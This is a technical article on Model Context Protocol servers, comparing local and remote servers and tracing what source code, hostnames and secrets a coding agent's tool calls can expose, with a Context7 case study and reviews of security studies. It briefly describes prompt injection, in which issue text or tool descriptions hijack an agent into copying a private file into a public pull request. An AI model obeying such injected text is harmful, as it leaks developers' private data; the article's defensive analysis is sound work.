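# Local and remote MCP servers: what a coding agent can leak through each

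## What makes an MCP server local or remote?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard that AI applications use to call outside tools. Developers use it mostly to connect AI models to things like issue trackers, databases and design files. A coding agent is an AI model that reads a code repository, edits files, runs commands and calls tools for a developer. An MCP server is a program or service that offers the agent tools through the protocol. Some servers, called "local", are small programs that start on the developer's own machine. Others, called "remote", are services that a company runs on its own computers, and the agent reaches them over the internet, usually after a login. The difference matters to anyone worried about source code or passwords leaving the machine, but the terms are not as precise as they seem.

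Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug reported on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The agent's application creates a separate client to connect to each MCP server. The client for the GitHub server requests a list of the server's tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its inputs. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh et al., 2026), a dataset of MCP software, records the tools of one such server, including `get_issue`, `get_file_contents` and `create_pull_request`. The model picks `get_issue` and fills in its arguments, which are the repository name and the issue number. The client sends these to the server, which fetches the issue from GitHub and returns the text as the tool result. The application adds the result to the model's conversation, and the model continues, perhaps reading a few files and then proposing a change with `create_pull_request`.

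### The two standard transports

A transport is the channel that carries these messages. The *Overview* of transports in the Model Context Protocol specification (28 July 2026 revision) defines two standard transports, stdio and Streamable HTTP, and allows developers to build others. Both carry the same messages in JSON, a plain-text data format, and a tool call means the same thing over either.

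With stdio (standard input and output), the client starts the server as a subprocess. The client writes JSON messages to the server's input stream and reads messages from its output stream, one per line, with no line breaks inside a message. The server can write logs to a separate error stream, which the client may keep or ignore. To end the connection, the client closes the input stream, waits, and kills the process if it has not exited. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* page specifies the message format and how the process starts and stops, but it does not limit which files the process opens or which network hosts it contacts.

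With Streamable HTTP, the server is an independent process that can handle many clients at once. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the client to send every message to the same address as its own HTTP POST, the type of web request that carries a body. The server answers a request with either a single JSON object or a stream of events that ends in the final result.

Under the November 2025 revision, a client using the HTTP transport had to open a session before it could call a tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The July revision removed the opening handshake and the session header, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, and each request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities. An operator (the person or company that runs a remote server) can therefore put several identical copies of a server behind one address without a shared record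 of sessions. An older HTTP transport, HTTP+SSE, still works, but the maintainers have marked it for removal.

### Transport, location and operator

The Model Context Protocol project's architecture overview explains "local" and "remote" with an example of each. Claude Desktop launches a filesystem server, which "runs locally on the same machine because it uses the STDIO transport". Sentry, an error-tracking company, runs its server on its own platform over Streamable HTTP. In these examples, each label covers the transport between client and server, the machine that runs the server's code, and the party that operates the server. These are separate properties, and the transport matters least for leaks. Whatever the transport, code on the developer's machine can open the developer's files, and a company that receives a call's arguments can read them.

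Figma, a design tool whose files coding agents read to build matching interfaces, shows that these facts don't always go together, because developers can connect to it in several ways. One way is to run the npm package *figma-developer-mcp*. The instructions on its npm page have the developer add a launch command to a configuration file. The command uses npx, which downloads the package from npm and runs it, and it passes the developer's Figma access token to the program. The client starts the package and communicates with it over stdio, the code runs on the developer's machine, and nobody else operates it.

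Figma's desktop server also runs on the developer's machine, but the client does not launch it. According to Anthropic, the server works only while the Figma app is open with Dev Mode active, and it relies on the app's login. Playbooks' *Figma MCP server*, a third-party setup guide, lists it at port 3845 on 127.0.0.1 (localhost), the address a computer uses to reach itself. So this is a local server that uses HTTP. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* describes another server, for the company's secrets store, that a developer can run locally over stdio or Streamable HTTP.

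A local HTTP server accepts network connections, which a stdio server does not. The specification requires the HTTP server to check the Origin header, which identifies the site behind a browser request, and recommends that it listen only on localhost. Without these protections, a hostile web page could reach the server through DNS rebinding, a trick that makes the page's domain name point to the developer's machine.

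The same setup guide has an entry for the server that Figma hosts. It looks almost identical to the desktop entry, except that the address is on Figma's domain. The messages go to Figma's machines, and Figma runs the code that reads them.

The remaining arrangement is the easiest to mistake for a purely local server. A client that supports only stdio cannot connect to a hosted server, so the developer installs a bridge, a small local program that the client launches over stdio and that passes messages on to the hosted server. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini, 2026) classes programs that relay or translate MCP traffic as gateways, and a bridge is a gateway on the developer's own machine. The configuration file shows a launch command, as it would for any package, but the tool call arguments still go to the company that runs the hosted server.

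| Arrangement | Transport the client uses | Where the tool's code runs | Who operates it | Configuration entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package from npm | stdio | Developer's machine | Developer | Launch command |
| Figma's desktop server | Streamable HTTP | Developer's machine | Developer, through Figma's app | Localhost address |
| Figma's or Sentry's hosted server | Streamable HTTP | Vendor's machines | Vendor | Vendor's address |
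| Bridge to a hosted server | stdio | Vendor's machines | Vendor | Launch command |

An MCP server is local if its code runs on the same machine as the agent, and remote if it runs on someone else's machine and the client reaches it over the network. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) gives the usual rule for reading a configuration file, which is that a local server has a launch command and a remote server has a URL. The rule is a fair first guess, but it misclassifies Figma's desktop server, which has a URL and runs locally. It also misclassifies a bridge, which has a launch command but connects to a remote server, so the developer has to trust both the local program and the remote server.

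### How common each kind is

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) covers 8,060 servers and 341 clients collected from online marketplaces. As of August 2025, 339 of the clients supported stdio and only 95 supported Streamable HTTP, which helps explain why people needed bridges between the two. The paper's introduction gives different counts, 194 clients under HTTP+SSE and 130 under stdio, with no explanation for the difference. Those two numbers and a small remainder add up to 341, so the introduction probably lists each client under one transport, while the later count lists a client under every transport it supports.

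The official MCP registry stores descriptions of servers but no code. According to the Model Context Protocol project, an entry shows the client where to find the server, for instance under a package name or at a remote URL. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) is a newer count that covers the servers, based on two passes through the whole registry, 39 days apart.

| Servers in the official registry | 14 July 2026 | 22 August 2026 |
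|---|---|---|
| Package only | 8,340 (50.4%) | 10,530 (43.6%) |
| Hosted only | 7,057 (42.6%) | 12,004 (49.7%) |
| Both | 852 (5.1%) | 1,224 (5.1%) |
| Neither declared | 299 (1.8%) | 377 (1.6%) |
| Total | 16,548 | 24,135 |

Hosted servers overtook packages in those weeks, though Afsar avoids calling two snapshots a trend. Publishers fill in the entries themselves, and a bridge published as a package would count as a package.

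Many of the entries also don't work. Afsar drew 400 stdio packages at random from npm and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Only 195 completed the opening exchange with the client, while 150 failed and 53 needed credentials. For hosted servers, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found that 193 of the 464 confirmed in one scan were unreachable about three days later.

Internet scans can find hosted MCP servers but not stdio servers, and their totals depend heavily on what counts as a server. Padilla cites an estimate of more than 21,000 MCP endpoints open to the internet in May 2026. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from 28,715 candidate addresses and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid MCP reply.

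Published figures don't show how often coding agents connect to each kind of server in practice. Tounoussi and colleagues gathered 9,200 server entries from configuration files in public repositories, but they leave the split between local launches and remote endpoints for later research. Such a count would also miss configuration files that developers keep on their own machines.

### Privileges, exposure and three adversaries

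When a client launches a stdio server, the server normally runs under the developer's account, so it can read any file and open any network connection that the developer can. It may also receive secrets through environment variables, which are named values that a program gets when it starts. Developers often pass access keys this way, and the Figma package accepts its token in one. According to the Model Context Protocol project's security page, a stdio client and its server may have equivalent privileges, and the project does not treat attacks between them as vulnerabilities in the protocol.

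The usual remedy is a sandbox, in which the operating system or a container limits the files and network hosts that a process can reach. Red Hat recommends one for local servers. Neither transport includes a sandbox, so the developer or the agent's application has to supply it.

These distinctions affect outbound exposure, which is the data that can leave the developer's control through a channel and the parties that can receive it. A remote server receives what the client sends, and its operator holds whatever arrives, but the server cannot open a file on the developer's disk by itself. A local server receives the same kind of messages and, without a sandbox, can also read and send data that nobody passed to it. Whether it does so depends on its code, and some local servers send nothing anywhere.

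The simplest threat is a malicious server, which its author or operator built to steal. A legitimate server that an attacker later takes over is harder to guard against, because the developer was right to trust it at first. Li and Gao found two ways an attacker could take over a server. Setup examples on one marketplace exposed server owners' access tokens, and marketplaces kept linking to GitHub account names that their owners had given up and an attacker could claim.

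The third adversary attacks the agent, not the server. In the GitHub example, a stranger may have written the issue. If its text contains instructions to the agent and the model follows them, the agent has been hijacked through prompt injection. It could then, for example, copy a private file into the arguments of a `create_pull_request` call on a public repository. Vetting the server would not prevent this, because the server would carry out the call exactly as described.

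A person could still stop that call if the application asked first. Li and Gao report that four popular applications (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) ask by default, with an option to run tools automatically. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that 62.8% of 1,714 open-source applications run an enabled tool without asking for approval. Only about one in six of the applications it studied is built for software development, so the figure is at best a rough guide to coding agents.

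The three adversaries can overlap. A malicious server can hijack the agent without malicious code, using only the text of its tool descriptions, which the model reads. Li and Gao also scanned servers from four marketplaces and found 833 with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious descriptions. That suggests careless servers are much more common than hostile ones, but scanning published code and descriptions can't show what the operator of a hosted server does with the data it receives.

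## What leaves the machine when the agent calls a tool?

Suppose a coding agent is working in a company's private repository on a web application that uses the public framework Next.js. A test fails with output that names one of the company's own functions, `settleLedgerBatch`, and shows that the program could not find a database host called `ledger-db.corp.example`. The agent has a tool named `search_docs`, which searches the documentation of public software libraries. The model calls it with the library's name and a question that quotes both the function name and the error message. Anyone who reads the question learns that the company runs a ledger service and the internal hostname of its database, even though the question contains no password.

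The model provider already has both details. Most coding agents use a model that runs on the provider's computers, so the application has to send the provider the files and command output the model works from. The tool call can also send data to others, and the transport affects who they are less than a developer might expect.

### The call over stdio

If `search_docs` belongs to a stdio server, the client writes one line to the subprocess's input stream:

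```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"search_docs","arguments":{"library":"next.js","query":"settleLedgerBatch() throws getaddrinfo ENOTFOUND ledger-db.corp.example in a route handler"},"_meta":{"io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28","io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":{"name":"ExampleAgent","version":"1.0.0"},"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{}}}}
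```

The model writes the `arguments`, and the client adds the `_meta` block. The Model Context Protocol specification requires every request to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities. It also recommends including the client's name and version unless the client is configured to omit them. The protocol does not verify the self-reported name. The line carries no credential, because a stdio server takes its credentials from the environment rather than an OAuth login.

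So far the line has only gone from one process to another on the same machine, without crossing a network. What happens next depends on the server's code. If the server searches an index on the developer's disk, the question may stay on the machine, but if the index is on a company's computers, the server opens its own HTTPS connection and sends the question there.

The protocol covers the messages between client and server, not that second request. The server's reply holds the content, an error flag and usually the server's name and version, but it does not list the hosts the server contacted. A result from a local index and a result from a distant API therefore look the same to the client, and so to the model and the developer.

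Tracing can fill part of this gap. The July 2026 revision reserves metadata keys for OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how a request travels through several programs. With those keys, one trace can follow a tool call through the server and on to whatever the server calls, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the server's author has to add tracing and send the records somewhere the developer's team can read them. An author who wants to hide a request can leave it out of the trace.

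The server can also read and send data beyond its arguments, which the next section takes up.

### The call over Streamable HTTP

If `search_docs` belongs to a remote server, the client sends this, along with two routine headers that name the data formats:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: docs.example
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_docs
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
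Mcp-Param-Library: next.js

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call","params":{ ...as in the stdio line... }}
```

A call to a remote server has the same JSON body as before, but the body always leaves the machine. The operator receives the question, the function name and the database host, along with the name and version of the developer's application, which the client now sends with every call instead of once per session. The operator also sees the network address the connection comes from. This is usually the developer's, although some AI providers connect to remote servers from their own cloud.

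The client receives the access token through OAuth and attaches it to requests, and the model does not write it. Authorization is optional in MCP, so some servers require no token. For servers that do, the June 2025 MCP rules required the client to send it in a header on every HTTP request. A checklist for the July 2026 revision from Arcade, a vendor in this market, still shows the token in the same header.

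HTTPS encrypts the request's headers and body, so someone watching the network learns little more than the server's domain name. But a load balancer or gateway in front of the server often decrypts the request, and some companies also run their own gateway to decrypt and check what their developers send out. Any machine that decrypts the request can read all of it.

Since the July revision, gateways can route and authorize requests directly on the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Before that, they had to parse the JSON body to find out which tool a request was calling. A server that processes the body must reject the request if the headers and body disagree, so a client cannot name a harmless tool in the header and call another one in the body.

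This helps a security team see what its agents are doing. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* points out that access logs and dashboards can now show MCP operations instead of a stream of identical POSTs. But more systems now hold a record of the calls. For `search_docs`, the record is only a tool name. When a client reads a resource (a file or record that a server offers for reading), `Mcp-Name` carries the resource's address instead. The Model Context Protocol specification's example is the full path of a configuration file.

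### Arguments in the headers

The last header in the example, `Mcp-Param-Library`, comes from a property called `x-mcp-header`, which a server's developer can add to any suitable argument in a tool's input schema. The client must then copy that argument's value into a separate header whenever the model calls the tool. The argument also stays in the request body.

Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026), the proposal that introduced the option, gives the example of a database tool that takes a region and an SQL query. The server marks the region so that a load balancer can send the request to the right data centre without reading the query. The proposal's other examples are a customer identifier and a priority level. All three are short labels that tell an outsider little.

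A server could also mark the `query` argument of `search_docs`. The rules allow strings, integers and booleans, require a valid, unique header name, and restrict where in the schema the marked argument may sit. A free-text question at the top level meets these rules. Clients must discard a tool whose markings break them, but no rule lets a client keep a sensitive argument out of the headers. If a client omits the header, the server must reject the request.

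As a safeguard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that server developers not mark passwords, API keys, tokens or personal data for inclusion in headers, because network intermediaries can see header values. The list does not include internal function names or host names, though a careful developer would presumably leave free text unmarked.

The headers can carry long, multi-line text. When a value contains characters that a header does not allow, such as the line breaks in a stack trace, the client encodes it in Base64. Anyone can reverse that encoding, and the proposal warns server developers that it gives no confidentiality. The proposal sets no size limit. Limits in common web infrastructure range from about 4 to 8 kilobytes on some servers to 128 kilobytes on others, so a question with a long error message would usually fit.

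Copying the argument into a header makes it more likely to end up in logs, because many systems log headers and not bodies. A company may pass its logs to an outside monitoring service, whose staff could then read the database host. The copy gives the operator nothing new, since the argument is already in the body, and it gives no new access to a gateway that has decrypted the request. With stdio there are no headers, and clients may ignore the marking.

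### The way back

The server returns its result to the client, either as a line on the output stream or as the HTTP response. The client then gives the result to the model. If the model runs on a provider's computers, the client has to send the result there, whichever transport the server uses.

With a hosted model, the application sends tool results to the model provider along with the rest of the conversation. This hardly matters for public documentation, but it matters a good deal when the server returns something private. Suppose a stdio server searches a folder of internal design notes and never opens a network connection. If the developer asks about the ledger service and the server returns three pages of notes, the application sends those pages to the provider, even though the server itself sent nothing off the machine. Results can also be large. Besides text and images, the protocol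 allows a server to embed whole files, and the specification's example is a source file from a project. Only a model that runs on the developer's own machine, or elsewhere under the developer's control, avoids sending results to an outside provider.

The model can also send out text it has already read by copying it into the arguments of a later call. The protocol now relies on this. Since the July revision removed sessions, a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier, and the model includes it in the next call. The mechanism doesn't limit the model to copying identifiers, or to sending text only to the server it came from. A hijacked agent exploits the same ability, as a later section describes.

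One tool call can also take several requests. A server may reply that it needs more input, such as the user's GitHub name. The client collects that input and repeats the original call with it attached, so the server receives the arguments again, along with whatever the user typed.

### A test with Context7

Context7, a documentation-search service from the software company Upstash, suits a test of the local form because developers can connect to it either way. Upstash's setup instructions for the code editor Cursor include one configuration with the address of Context7's hosted server and another with an npx command that starts the package locally. A developer worried about the ledger query might well choose the local one.

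Upstash's *Context7 Platform*, the README of the project's public repository, weakens the case for that choice. The repository contains the MCP server's source code, but the API backend, parser and crawler are private. The package therefore has no documentation to search and has to query Context7's API for every answer.

In an older copy of the Context7 server's source code on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, the search function puts the query unchanged into a URL on Context7's domain as a parameter, adds headers with the API key if the developer supplied one, and fetches the URL. The design is still the same, though the endpoints have changed. Context7's current API guide maps each MCP tool to one web endpoint, and `query-docs` corresponds to a GET request whose parameters include the library's identifier and the query.

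The hosted server appears to be the same program in another place. The older code on Glama has a single entry point that can serve either stdio or HTTP. Context7's *Data Privacy* lists what the API receives, and the list covers both forms:

- the query and the library's name or identifier
- the API key, if there is one
- the client's name and version, and the version of the Context7 server
- an MCP session ID and, for some installations, the name of a plugin
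- the transport type, "stdio" or "http"
- for hosted deployments, the developer's IP address in encrypted form

The fifth item shows that queries to the local server also leave the machine, since Context7 would have no reason to record "stdio" if they didn't. The function name and the database host reach Context7 whichever configuration the developer picks. The developer's IP address does too, because the local package connects to the API directly.

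The developer's question may go out twice. Context7's `resolve-library-id` tool, which finds the right library before `query-docs` searches it, also requires the question or task so that it can rank the matches. Naming the exact library in the prompt avoids this first call.

An older version of Context7's documentation, which Glama still carries, said "Your queries never leave your machine" and then explained that the client sends extracted topics. The current page promises that the developer's original prompts and code stay with the AI assistant, and that only search queries written by the assistant go to the API. This protects most of the conversation, but in the ledger example the model's query contains the host name, even though the developer's prompt might have been only "fix the failing test".

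Context7 tries to prevent this through its tool descriptions. According to the privacy page, they instruct the assistant to remove API keys, passwords, credentials, personal data and proprietary code. A copy of the `query-docs` description on Glama gives all of these except proprietary code as examples of "sensitive or confidential information". The same description asks for a specific question with relevant details, and an error message is one of the most relevant details a query can include. The model has to balance the two instructions, and the search function doesn't appear to run any check on the developer's machine that would catch a mistake.

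Context7 sends the queries it receives to outside language models, which pick the most relevant passages. An earlier copy of its *Data Privacy* page named OpenAI, Google Gemini and Anthropic as providers. On the current page, Context7 doesn't name the providers but promises that they do not train on the data. It also stores queries anonymously, except those from Enterprise customers, to measure and improve its results, and it keeps API logs for 30 days. Anonymous storage removes the link to an account but leaves details such as `ledger-db.corp.example` in the query text.

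Upstash also sells an on-premise edition of Context7, which runs the API server and document index in containers on the customer's own network and uses the customer's own model keys. Upstash says that queries never leave the customer's infrastructure. According to its privacy page, however, on-premise deployments forward lookups of public documentation, such as a question about Next.js, to Context7's cloud when needed. Context7 leaves the text of these queries out of its application logs and benchmarking. Customers can also turn off public documentation, but they then lose access to it.

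Skipping MCP does not keep the question on the machine either. Upstash offers a mode in which the agent passes the question as an argument to a command-line program, `ctx7`, which searches the same index.

This doesn't make Context7 careless, since it publishes a fuller account of its data handling than the protocol requires, and a search service has to receive the query. Running the package locally lets the developer inspect and modify its code, but the query still leaves the machine, and the package adds a program that runs under the developer's account. Another documentation server might well ship its index as a file and answer without any connection. Its configuration entry would look much the same, with a launch command and a package name, so the developer has to read the code or watch the network traffic to tell the two apart.

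### What the approval prompt can show

The last chance to stop the ledger query is just before the client sends it. The Model Context Protocol's page on tools recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before calling it, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration", but it doesn't require any particular interface. An application that follows the recommendation would display the tool's name and arguments, and a developer who read them would have a fair chance of noticing the database host.

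The prompt would be as informative for the local package as for the hosted server. In both cases it shows what the client is about to send to the server, but not what the server will send onward. A developer who sees a query addressed to a program on the same machine has less reason to object to it. The recommendation also covers only the inputs, so a client may follow it fully without showing the metadata, the token, or which arguments it will copy into headers.

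Applications often run tools without asking the user (Section 1 gives the figures), and even some that do ask make an exception for tools that only read. A server can attach annotations to a tool, including a hint that it is read-only. Clients must treat these annotations as untrusted by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). What looks like a draft of another post, also under the name of Model Context Protocol (2026), reports that GitHub Copilot in VS Code asks for confirmation before running any tool not marked read-only.

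That exception suits documentation search poorly. The tool changes nothing on the server, so its author can honestly mark it read-only, but the call still discloses whatever the model put in the question. Upstash's README also suggests a rule that has the agent use Context7 for library questions without an explicit request. With that rule and a client that relies on the read-only hint, the query in the example would go out without the developer requesting or seeing it.

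The table shows who can read each part of the call, assuming the model runs on a provider's computers and the application shows the full arguments. If the model runs on the developer's machine, the model provider can't read any part of the call.

| Server | Who can read the arguments | Who can read the result | What the approval prompt shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, with its index on disk | Model provider, local server | Model provider, local server | Tool name and arguments |
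| Local, with an outside API (Context7's package) | Model provider, local server, API operator and the model companies it uses, any gateway that decrypts the traffic | The same parties | Tool name and arguments, but not the server's own request to the API |
| Remote (Context7's hosted server) | Model provider, operator and the model companies it uses, any gateway that decrypts the traffic | The same parties | Tool name and arguments, but not necessarily the metadata, token or copied headers |

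## What can a locally launched server read and send on its own?

A local server is a program on the developer's machine, so besides reading the arguments of its tool calls, it can open files and network connections that don't appear in any MCP message. How much it can reach depends on how it starts.

### From a configuration entry to a running process

Many coding agents keep their list of MCP servers in a configuration file. An entry for a stdio server looks roughly like this:

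```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "docs": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "example-docs-server"],
      "env": { "DOCS_API_KEY": "<key>" }
    }
  }
}
```

The client reads the entry and starts `npx` with those two arguments and with `DOCS_API_KEY` in its environment. If the package is not on the machine yet, npx downloads it and its dependencies, and `-y` skips the installation prompt. The new process runs under the same user account as the client, which is normally the developer's own.

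The server's code starts running before the client sends it any message. The client may then ask which protocol versions the server supports, and after that it requests the list of tools. Any code at the start of the program therefore runs before the model can pick a tool or the application can ask the developer to approve a call.

A separate program that the server launches can keep running after the session ends, because the shutdown steps in the Model Context Protocol specification apply to the server process itself. If the server crashes, the specification recommends that the client restart it.

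A local server can receive environment variables beyond those the developer lists in its `env` block. The developer's shell often holds cloud keys and package-registry tokens, and the specification's stdio page has no rule about which variables the client passes on, so each client's developers decide. One client could pass the whole environment, giving a documentation server cloud keys it has no use for. Another could pass only a few basics, such as the home directory and the program search path. The shorter list is better, but the server can still open the shell's startup files or a project's `.env` file, which often contain the same keys.

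Keys in an agent's settings can also leak without an MCP server. According to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, the security firm Check Point examined about 46,500 published packages and found 428 that accidentally included a local Claude Code settings file. Roughly one in 13 of those files held working npm tokens or keys for GitHub or Hugging Face.

### What the process can reach

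Without a sandbox, the server can do what any other program under the developer's account can do.

| Resource | Examples | What stands in the way by default |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The repository, other projects, shell history | File permissions, which let in the developer's own programs |
| Environment variables | The key in the `env` block and anything else the client passes on | The client's choice of variables |
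| Stored credentials | SSH keys, cloud credentials | File permissions again, unless a key has a passphrase or sits in a protected store |
| Services on localhost | Development databases, other local MCP servers | A password or token, if the service requires one |
| Internal network | Company databases and APIs | The company's firewall and each service's login |
| Internet | Any host, including an attacker's | Often nothing, though some companies filter outgoing connections |

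In the ledger example, the documentation server could read the database settings in the repository. Once the developer joined the company's private network, the server could connect to `ledger-db.corp.example` itself. It could then send what it found to any host on the internet, and the agent's log of tool calls would show only an ordinary documentation search.

Developers tend to leave services on localhost open because they assume nobody else can connect. A local HTTP server has to check the Origin header (Section 1), which works against web pages because the browser sets the header, but an ordinary program can send any header. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also recommends that local HTTP servers require an authorization token or use a channel with restricted access, such as a Unix domain socket.

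If the agent runs on a rented cloud machine, a local server can also query the cloud provider's metadata service at 169.254.169.254, which can hand out the machine's own credentials. The same guidance warns that hostile remote servers can trick a client into requesting this address, but a local server can request it directly.

### What the specification and the guidance require

The stdio page doesn't limit which files a server may read or which network hosts it may contact, and the Model Context Protocol overview of transports adds no limits. A server could upload the developer's home directory while answering tool calls correctly without breaking any rule on the stdio page.

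The firm requirements for local servers in the Model Context Protocol security guidance apply only to clients that offer one-click setup, where the developer adds a server by pressing a button. Such a client must show the exact command in full, warn that it will run code on the developer's system, and wait for approval. Among other measures, clients should sandbox the server by starting it with minimal privileges, restricting its access to files and the network, and letting the user grant more access where needed. In specifications of this kind, "should" marks a recommendation, so whoever builds the client may depart from it for good reason.

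A client can therefore follow every "must" and still start the server without restricting it. A developer who pastes an entry into the file doesn't see the consent dialog. This guidance comes from the November 2025 revision. Some coding agents do restrict what they launch, and a later section compares those restrictions.

The same page recommends stdio for local servers because it lets only the MCP client access the server. This is sound advice for protecting the server from other programs on the machine, but it doesn't protect the developer from the server.

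### Inside the same trust boundary?

In their study of authentication on remote servers, Zhou and colleagues write that a stdio server "remains within the same trust boundary as the host" (the agent's application) and describe the user's device as a "default-trusted environment" for local servers. These are background remarks. The study tested remote servers, and its threat model assumes that the user's device is not compromised, so it offers no evidence either way about local code.

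The remark is right about privileges, and it matches the MCP project's own view of stdio clients and servers, described in Section 1. But a stdio server can still send the data it receives off the machine. Context7's local package, for example, openly forwards every query to Context7's API. The missing boundary also means that a hostile server runs with the same privileges as the agent, so a single untrustworthy package in the configuration file is enough to expose the agent and the developer's files.

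A developer can usually check within a minute whether a server runs on their own machine. Trust in its code should depend on who wrote it, who can publish new versions, and whether anyone has read it. A script the developer wrote last week and a package from an unknown marketplace author run in the same place. Running code locally lets the developer inspect it, modify it, watch its traffic or sandbox it, but if they do none of these, running it locally adds risk. If nobody has vetted the author, a hosted version of the tool would expose less, because the operator would receive only what the client sent. Any check holds only for the version checked, since a package can become malicious after approval.

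### What studies of server code found

Three research groups have studied what MCP servers do with these privileges. They measured different things, and none found out how many local servers steal data.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 servers from the marketplace MCP Market. Their program parsed the code without running it and looked for four kinds of sensitive function calls. It found network calls in 1,438 servers (56%), system calls such as starting another program in 1,237 (48%), file calls in 613 (24%) and direct memory operations in 25 (1%).

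These counts measure capability, not misuse. A weather server has to make network calls to be useful, and a server that runs Git has to start another program. The scan skipped third-party dependencies, so it would miss a file read inside a library. It covered both hosted and local servers, though the paper discusses the risks mainly as those of local programs.

One of the paper's conclusions does not follow from its data. The authors report that servers with 0 to 10 GitHub stars accounted for 1,837 calls, far more than popular ones, and conclude that less popular servers use riskier functions. But the "calls" in that table add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, so the table evidently counts servers. Most servers in the sample simply have few stars. Dividing by the size of each group gives a different picture:

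| GitHub stars | Servers | With network calls | With system calls | With file calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| More than 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |

Popular servers are more likely to start programs and open files, probably because they are larger and do more. This doesn't make them more dangerous, but a high star count is no sign that a server avoids these operations.

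In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran servers instead of reading their code. They collected 100 popular MCP repositories, managed to start and briefly test 35, and then reran 33 of these with a larger set of tool calls. Their software chose tools that looked harmless, filled in the arguments automatically, and planted recognisable marker values in the environment, files and arguments. It also compared the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas with any sign of network activity during the run.

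| Tools suggest outside connections | Signs of network activity in the run | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | No | 14 |
| No | Yes | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

Nine servers showed signs of network activity, and for four of them the tool metadata did not indicate it. In one of the four, a desktop configuration tool tried to reach an outside host that supports a browser, and the monitor blocked the connection. This looks like routine maintenance rather than theft, but a developer who had read the tool list would not have expected it. The other three cases may be similar, or the software may have misjudged the tool descriptions.

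The numbers are small, and the method tends to miss things. The 14 servers that declared outside connections but made none may only have lacked a login or realistic input. The software also did not monitor all network traffic. In an earlier trial on 30 test programs, it failed on two, both of which imitated malware that quietly contacts its controller. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a server is safe, particularly if its author is trying to hide something.

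A server can also leak data through its tool results. In 12 of the 33 servers, a planted marker came back in text that the model would read. Some of these cases were trivial, such as an error message that repeated its input. But one server's tool for inspecting the environment returned the planted variable word for word. With a hosted model, a real key in that variable would go to the model provider as part of the tool result, without the server opening any connection.

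Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, searched for careless handling of secrets on a much larger scale. They analysed the code of 10,655 servers to see whether passwords, keys or personal data could flow somewhere others might see them, such as a log, an outgoing web request or a tool result. They flagged 1,317 servers, or 12.4%. They checked 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192. They also report no missed cases, but they can't establish that from a sample of flagged servers, because any missed cases would be among the servers they didn't flag.

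The headline figure sounds worse than the breakdown. A server can appear in more than one row here:

| What the analysis found | Servers |
|---|---|
| Passwords, keys or tokens printed or logged | 1,110 |
| Personal data printed or logged | 628 |
| Secrets written directly into the code | 293 |
| Sensitive values that reach a web request or tool result | 43 |
| Reads of sensitive files, such as private keys | 18 |
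| Contents of sensitive files that reach a web request or tool result | 10 |

Most of the exposure is through logging. At most 53 servers, about 0.5% of the total, had a traced path from a secret to a web request or tool result, and some of those may be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a server reads its Brave search key from the environment and puts it in a request header. That is the normal way to use such a key, and it leaks nothing if the header goes to Brave, which already has the key.

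Secrets in a stdio server's logs can still leak, because the client may forward those logs elsewhere. Printing a secret to standard output is worse, because that is where the MCP messages go. Another of the paper's examples prints an authentication key this way. The client would receive the key as a malformed message, and what happened to it next would depend on how the client handles errors.

Together the studies suggest that a typical server has more access than its tool list shows, and that servers often expose secrets by accident. Scanning for risky calls is a poor way to detect deliberate theft, because legitimate servers use the same functions.

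### The dispute over launch commands

The `command` and `args` values in a configuration entry specify what the operating system runs, so whoever controls them can run any program under the account that reads the entry. This consequence of the launch sequence caused a public argument in April 2026.

According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, researchers at the security company OX Security found that any operating-system command they entered in GPT Researcher, an AI research agent that lets its user configure a custom stdio server, ran on the machine hosting the agent. The command ran even when the supposed MCP server failed to start, and the user got an error message afterwards. OX first suspected LangChain, whose adapter GPT Researcher uses, and then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code.

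The company then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. It reports more than 30 disclosures to software makers and ten entries in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities, all rated high or critical. It also says it ran commands on six live services with paying customers, and it estimates that the flaw put 200,000 servers and millions of agents at risk.

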